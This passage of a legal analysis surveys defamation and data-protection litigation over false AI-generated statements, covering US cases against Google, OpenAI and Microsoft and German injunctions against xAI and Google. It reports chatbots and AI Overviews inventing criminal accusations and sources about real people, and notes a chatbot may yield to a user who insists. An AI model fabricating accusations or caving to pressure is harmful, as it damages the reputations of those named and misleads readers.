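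She also counted in Starbuck's favour his allegation that Google's AI invents its sources, because courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of actual malice. That inference is sound for reporters, who know whether they have made up a source, but much weaker for a chatbot, which can invent one without anybody at Google knowing.

Google's remaining argument was about harm. Delaware courts may presume that a defamatory statement caused harm, but courts in Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, do not. Tennessee does accept emotional distress as harm, however, and Starbuck described his fear that someone might attack him or his family because of the accusations. Adams found that sufficient for now under either state's law.

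### Keene, Wolf River and Google's AI Overviews

Two other cases concern AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google shows at the top of its search results. Many people can see the same Overview without opening a chatbot, so a plaintiff may find it easier to prove publication.

James Keene is an author whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. It tells how the FBI sent Keene, then in prison for a drug offence, to befriend a suspected serial killer who was serving a life sentence. According to Keene's complaint, Google's AI Overviews in May 2025 first stated, citing Wikipedia, that he was serving life without parole, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. The complaint says Wikipedia contained no such statement. Google's AI may have attributed the suspected killer's sentence to Keene.

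In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, allowed Keene's claim against Google to proceed (Reason, *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim*, 2026). Google had argued in a January brief that ordinary users would not take an Overview as fact because of its disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Durkin did not decide whether that is right. He treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). Keene also counts as a limited-purpose public figure and must prove actual malice.

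Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, mainly adding allegations about notice. He says that he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI. The complaint alleges that an Overview nevertheless described him again on 15 June 2026 as serving a life sentence without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina. It also lists statements from July and September 2026 that he was a "drug/gun dealer", a former drug "kingpin" and part of a weapons conspiracy. Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced a gun charge or was a kingpin. Google had not responded to these allegations by mid-October.

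The allegation about June 2026 helps him most, because the false statement is essentially the one he says Google had already apologised for. The later allegations are less clear-cut. US defamation law generally overlooks minor errors if the gist of a statement is true, so a court may have to decide how much worse "marijuana and weapons" is than marijuana alone. Under Article 16 of the GDPR, he could ask Google to correct the word "weapons" without having to show that it affected his reputation.

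Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels in Minnesota, sued Google in a state court in 2025. The company says an AI Overview falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it, and it put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back on 9 January 2026 because Google had moved it too late. According to yam News, there was no sign by mid-November that the state court had ruled on whether the Overview was defamatory.

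Wolf River's case could become the most informative of the four. Wolf River has quantified its losses, which Walters could not do. If the court also treats the company as a private figure, Wolf River would probably have to prove only negligence. A judge or jury would then have to decide how much care a company should take before its AI generates a statement that someone is being sued.

A law review survey of such disputes by the retired Texas judge John Browning (2026) includes an earlier case about a mix-up. Jeffery Battle, a businessman, sued Microsoft because its search engine had merged his biography with that of a man with almost the same name who went to prison for seditious conspiracy. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the word "however" joined the two biographies, and each half was true of one of the men. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration,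 which is private, so the case will probably provide no guidance.

### What a complaint to the company changes

Walters lost on actual malice partly because nobody at OpenAI could have known that ChatGPT would accuse him of embezzlement. A company that has received a complaint cannot make that argument as easily. A refusal to retract a false statement can also support an inference of actual malice, as Adams noted.

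But a company cannot tell from a complaint about one false statement what others its model will generate. If Starbuck's letters in the summer of 2025 were about accusations of sexual assault, Google could not have known from them that its AI would describe a shooting in October. Google could then argue that, even if it had read the letters, it did not know about the false statement he is suing over.

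Whether that argument works depends on whether one counts all the chatbot's answers about Starbuck or only its accusations. Suppose that after the second letter, Google's staff had asked the chatbot about him 1,000 times, and 50 answers had accused him of a crime, all falsely (the numbers are invented). Any one answer would have had only a 5% chance of being defamatory, so Google could say that it did not expect the next one to be. But any one accusation would have been almost certain to be false. Starbuck is suing over the accusations, so the share of accusations that are false seems the right measure. A newspaper that kept printing a source's stories after learning that all 50 earlier ones were invented could not defend itself by pointing out that the source usually had no story to offer.

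Google can avoid having such figures by not running the test. Under US law, failing to investigate is not in itself actual malice, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be. A company may therefore be better off under the actual malice standard if it knows little about its own product. Canada's regulators took the opposite approach with OpenAI, and negligence is closer to theirs because a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have run the test.

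In Keene's case, Google may have fixed the May 2025 error in one model, only for a later model to repeat it a year afterwards. That would look like carelessness, which is not enough for actual malice. His claim would be stronger if Google's records showed that it had apologised but done nothing, or had chosen not to block the words "life sentence" in Overviews about him because the filter was too much trouble.

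### When a disclaimer helps

A disclaimer matters more in defamation law than in data protection law, because a court in a defamation case considers how a reasonable reader would understand the words. If a label makes it obvious that a text is invented, the text does not state facts about anyone.

The warnings in *Walters* helped OpenAI because, unlike a general notice, they concerned the specific answer in dispute. American courts have also long held people liable for repeating a rumour even if they say they cannot vouch for it, and "AI may include mistakes" is a vaguer caution than that. Goldman observes that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if general disclaimers were always enough.

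Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers when she ruled on the motion to dismiss, because she did not know what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who had read about Starbuck had seen them. She also pointed out that *Walters* was decided after the parties had gathered evidence, and that Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. A plaintiff there need only show that a reader would understand it as defamatory. Riehl's disbelief would therefore have helped OpenAI less in Delaware than it did in Georgia.

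Google's argument in *Keene* is harder to accept than OpenAI's in *Walters*. Google describes Overviews as starting points for research, but it places them above the links that a researcher would use. Someone who asked about Keene's net worth wanted a fact, and the Overview allegedly stated as fact that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth".

A disclaimer can also be evidence of care, and Cason treated OpenAI's warnings partly as such evidence. That argument is much weaker once somebody has reported a particular error, as it is in data protection law. If Starbuck could prove his theory that Google defamed him on purpose, a disclaimer would presumably give Google no protection, though Adams noted that Google had cited no case on the point.

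### Whether Section 230 protects AI companies

American websites usually have a much simpler defence to defamation claims. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a forum user writes that Mark Walters is an embezzler, Walters can sue the user but not the forum, even if the forum ignores his complaints.

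None of the rulings described here decides whether this immunity covers text from an AI. It was not one of Cason's three grounds, and Google did not raise it in its motion against Starbuck. Volokh and Bambauer think it does not protect AI-generated content. The statute's text supports them, because it counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. To claim immunity, Google would have to name someone else who had supplied the story that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg, but no third party wrote that.

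The defence is more promising when a chatbot or an Overview repeats what it finds in a search. If a newspaper had falsely reported that Keene was a murderer and Google's AI had quoted the report, Google could argue that the newspaper provided the information, as with a snippet in an ordinary search result. Paraphrase is harder to classify, because a small change in wording can turn "a witness in a bribery case" into "a defendant". In Battle's case, other people had supplied both biographies, but the software produced the falsehood by joining them.

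Google may have had tactical reasons for leaving the Section 230 defence out of its motion. If it raised the defence and lost, other plaintiffs would cite the ruling against it. If Section 230 applied to chatbots, plaintiffs would also gain less from complaining. The law protects a forum that leaves a defamatory post up after being told about it, so Starbuck's letters would have made no difference to Google's liability.

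### What a winning plaintiff gets

A plaintiff who wins receives money, which can compensate for lost income, damage to reputation and emotional distress. On matters of public concern, presumed and punitive damages require actual malice even if the plaintiff is a private person. Bot Mutiny reports Keene asking only for money. In his amended complaint, he seeks at least $2.5 million on the first page and "$250.000.000" further on, and Bot Mutiny could find no explanation for the difference.

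None of the five disputes in yam News's review had led to an award of damages by 15 November 2026, and one of them, Brian Hood's in Australia, never reached a court. Suing is also expensive. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side in *Walters*, a case he thought should never have been brought.

American courts are reluctant to forbid speech, even false speech, because the First Amendment protects free expression. Some will order a defendant not to repeat a statement once a court has found it defamatory, as California's Supreme Court allowed in 2007. German courts can go further and order a company to stop making such a statement without proof of fault.

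Even an American order of this kind would probably not require Google to change a model. It would forbid one statement, for example that Starbuck shot a man in the leg, and let Google decide how to prevent it. An order to retrain the model would interfere with everything else it generates, nearly all of which is lawful, and would be difficult to defend on appeal.

A settlement can include terms that a court would not impose. Starbuck's agreement with Meta gave him a role in how the company deals with bias and hallucinations, which is more influence over a model than any judge has given a plaintiff in these cases. But this remedy is unusual, and a company is unlikely to offer it to a private person with no following.

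## German court orders against false AI statements

In Germany, unlike in the United States, someone who asks a court only to stop a false statement does not have to prove that anyone was careless. German regional courts have applied this rule to xAI and Google, in one case within four weeks of the plaintiff learning of the false text.

The rule combines two sections of the German Civil Code (BGB). Under section 823(1), anyone who deliberately or negligently injures certain rights must pay damages, and the courts count the right of personality, which protects reputation, among those rights. Section 1004 lets a property owner who has reason to fear further interference sue for an order against it, and the courts extend this by analogy to reputation. Unlike damages under section 823, the order does not require fault.

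Once a company has made an unlawful statement, the courts presume that it may do so again. Normally the company can rebut this only by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition. If a factual claim damages someone's reputation, the company must also show that the claim is true. These rules would help Marit Oste no more than American defamation law would, because both protect reputation.

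### The autocomplete ruling

German law calls the person responsible for an infringement a *Störer*, or interferer. Vetrugno (2026) explains that the law distinguishes direct from indirect interferers. A direct interferer causes the infringement by its own conduct and is responsible for it as such, while an indirect interferer contributes to someone else's infringement. For example, a search engine that merely links to a defamatory page is an indirect interferer and has to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious infringement.

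In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, had to decide how this scheme applied to Google's autocomplete. When users typed the name of a businessman who sold food supplements, Google suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud". The BGH held that Google was in principle responsible for the suggestions, because its own program had formed them from users' searches. But Google had to prevent a harmful suggestion only once it knew about the suggestion.

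If courts applied the 2013 model to chatbots, a company would not be liable for a false statement until someone reported it. OpenAI, for example, would not be liable for the murder story until Arve Hjalmar Holmen had written to it, and would then have to stop the story from appearing again.

### The Kiel and Hamburg cases

The Kiel Regional Court took a stricter view of automated text in February 2024 (case 6 O 151/23). The case concerned a business information website rather than a chatbot. The website used software to collect official notices about companies, attached one to the wrong company, and published that this company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court treated the operator as a direct interferer. Because the operator had chosen to publish through software, it could not escape liability by arguing that no human had been involved. The error resembles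 the mixed-up exam papers in *Nowak*, since a record about one company appeared under another's name.

In the Hamburg case, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a user on the social network X on 6 August 2025 with a list of German organisations that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. It attributed "a high share of federal funds" to Campact, a political campaign group. Campact denied receiving any money from the state, directly or indirectly.

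LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court (*Landgericht*), prohibited the claim by preliminary injunction on 23 September in case 324 O 461/25. It held no hearing, but xAI had a chance to respond in writing. Because the claim, in context, harmed Campact's reputation, xAI had to make a case that the claim was true, and xAI made none.

The judges rejected the idea that readers discount a statement because an AI generated it. Grok's answers are described as based on facts, so users may even give them more weight. As the operator of the @grok account, xAI had at least "adopted" the statement by presenting it there.

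The order is useful to later plaintiffs, but its reasoning on adoption is only two sentences long. Courts developed the idea of adoption for content written by a third party, and no third party wrote Grok's answer. The judges also relied on the fact that the answer appeared on xAI's own public account. A ChatGPT answer appears only on one user's screen, so OpenAI could argue that it has not presented the answer to the public in the same way.

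For each violation, a court can fine xAI up to €250,000 or order up to six months' detention, with total detention capped at two years. These are standard upper limits, and the court valued the dispute at only €10,000. No later ruling in the case is known.

As an organisation, Campact could not have used the GDPR. The court relied instead on German constitutional law, which extends the right of personality to associations.

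### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In January 2026, Google searches for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam" produced two damaging AI Overviews. Google's autocomplete had suggested the second search term. Both Overviews began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and unrelated companies. They cited a law firm's warning, which was about other businesses and did not mention the publisher.

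The publisher's lawyers emailed Google a complaint on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to a form. They filled it in, and about three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced a similar text.

In its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026) held Google liable as a direct interferer. An ordinary search result leads to somebody else's page, but the Overview answered the question in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Only Google could influence the algorithms. Older rulings limit search engines' duties because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The judges thought these rulings did not apply to the Overview, because people can find their way around the internet with ordinary links alone.

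They were most persuasive about the gap the older model would leave. The law firm had not accused the publisher of anything, so the publisher could not sue the firm. If Google had to act only on obvious errors, nobody would have to stop a false accusation that took some checking to disprove.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, which has to be lawful even for people who read no further. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. This reasoning answers the argument Google makes about disclaimers in the American *Keene* case.

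The court left open the possibility that Google has to check an Overview only after someone objects to it. It did not have to decide this because the publisher had objected by email and through the form. It clearly rejected limiting Google's responsibility to obvious infringements, since Google can compare its text with the sources without contacting their authors. That goes further than the CJEU's test of manifest inaccuracy for search links in *TU and RE*.

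However, the court refused to prohibit the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publisher's affidavit had not addressed it. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google has disputed the decision.

Days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court ruled on a perfume company's trade mark and competition claims over AI answers about imitation scents. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the Munich court treated the text as Google's own statement, while the Berlin court focused on liability after notice. The rulings do not directly conflict because they involved different areas of law, but a higher court will probably have to settle how much a complaint matters. Earlier, in September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected surgeons' objections to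 an AI Overview about an operation. According to PPC Land, the court considered the text "ultimately not false" when read in full.

### A doctor and another man's conviction

The Aachen Regional Court's order of 24 September 2026 (8 O 268/26) is the closest German counterpart to Holmen's complaint, because it protects an individual. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. On 28 August, he learned from a colleague that Google's AI Mode, which generates longer answers than an Overview, was attributing a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to him. These all concerned another former professor.

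He wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed, and searches with other terms produced similar texts. The court then prohibited three versions of the text. It accepted the doctor's affidavit as sufficient evidence that the claims were false, and it already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. Holmen could swear a similar affidavit, which would largely solve the problem of proving that a crime never happened.

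The Aachen judges followed the Munich court in holding Google responsible for what its AI generates, and stressed that Google had known of the error and refused to act. They also thought Google could easily have checked the statements, writing that it would have found them false if it had entered the doctor's objections into its own AI.

That may have been true of this answer, but it is a poor general test. A chatbot may repeat a false claim, as ChatGPT did in the Canadian regulators' test. It may also give in to a user who insists, so someone with a real conviction might get it to agree that he had none. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is much more reliable. In the doctor's case, the comparison should have shown that the sources were about another man.

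### What the GDPR adds

The doctor, unlike Campact, could also have relied on the GDPR, but he would still have needed German law for an order against future statements. The CJEU explained why in *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23) of 4 September 2025. A bank employee had mistakenly sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to one of the applicant's former colleagues. The applicant sought compensation and an order barring the bank from disclosing such data again, but did not ask for erasure.

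The court held that the GDPR gives someone in his position no right to a preventive order of this kind. But the GDPR does not stop member states from providing one, and German law does. In March 2025, for example, LG Bamberg's *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025), a case about a credit score, treated the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions as a protective law under section 823(2) BGB. Together with section 1004, section 823(2) supports a stop order. Courts could treat the accuracy principle the same way, but whether they will is not settled. This would help Oste because the claim would depend on a breach of the GDPR, not on damage to her reputation.

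The GDPR helps more with compensation. Under *Quirin Privatbank*, fear or annoyance can count as damage under Article 82 if the person proves that the breach caused both the feeling and its negative consequences. Courts may not adjust the amount to the company's degree of fault or reduce it because the person has also obtained a stop order. Under German law alone, courts award money for injured personality rights only in serious cases. Holmen's fear that a neighbour will believe the murder story is the kind of harm the CJEU described, though he would still have to prove a breach.

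People can bring these claims without waiting for the Irish regulator. Article 79 of the GDPR lets them sue in the country where they live, and the Munich court accepted the publisher's case because the publisher is based there.

### When the falsehood returns in other words

By its wording, the Hamburg order prohibits a statement "as it occurred" in one post. heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes its effect more broadly, as a duty to ensure that the AI no longer falsely claims that taxpayers finance Campact. The broader description is closer to how German courts enforce such orders, because they also apply a ban to statements with the same core meaning. Otherwise, a company could avoid the ban by slightly rewording the statement.

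So "Campact lives off federal subsidies" would violate the order. A claim that a foreign government funds Campact is probably a different statement, and Campact would need a new order against it. German orders therefore work better against mix-ups such as the doctor's, where the same false conviction keeps returning, than against random inventions such as the story about Holmen.

None of the three orders against xAI and Google requires a change to a model's weights. The post on X is easy to delete. For new answers, xAI could have a second model check every draft that mentions Campact for the claim about state funding, in any wording, or it could put the correct information in the prompt. Either would be less crude than blocking the group's name. Google could more simply show only ordinary links when someone searches for the doctor's name, and the public would lose little.

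No filter will catch every version of a false claim. If Grok answered 40,000 questions about Campact a year and made the claim in 5% of its answers, a filter that caught 99% of those 2,000 answers would still let 20 through, and each could count as a violation of the order. A court can issue the order without finding the company at fault, but it can impose a fine under section 890 of the Code of Civil Procedure only if the company was at fault for the violation. xAI would therefore want to show that it had tested many wordings, repeated the tests with each new model and acted quickly on reports. If it had only deleted the original post, a court would probably find it negligent.

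Google told the Munich court that there was no longer a risk of repetition because its software now generated a different text, which warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court rejected this argument because Google had signed no undertaking and admitted it could not rule out that the algorithms would produce the old statements again. On this reasoning, OpenAI could not defeat an established legal claim by Holmen merely by pointing out that ChatGPT now searches the web. An order also binds the company whichever model it uses, so the company would be in breach if a new model repeated an old accusation.

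The person who obtained the order has to notice a violation and prove it. LG Berlin II (2026) observed that Google's AI generates a new answer each time and that nobody can reliably reproduce it. Pfitzer advises people to save screenshots with the search term, date and time. This works for a doctor whose colleagues search for him, but someone whose accusers use a chatbot in private may never learn that a company is breaking the order.

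If users share screenshots of a false answer, the law on platforms applies to the copies. In 2019 the CJEU allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove posts equivalent to an unlawful one, provided Facebook did not have to assess the differences itself. In October 2026, Nicolaus reported in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* that German judges had sent the CJEU a dispute between the Green politician Renate Künast and Facebook's owner, Meta, over a false quotation. Limits on a platform's duty to look for variants should help AI companies less than platforms, at least in courts that treat a generated answer as the company's own statement.
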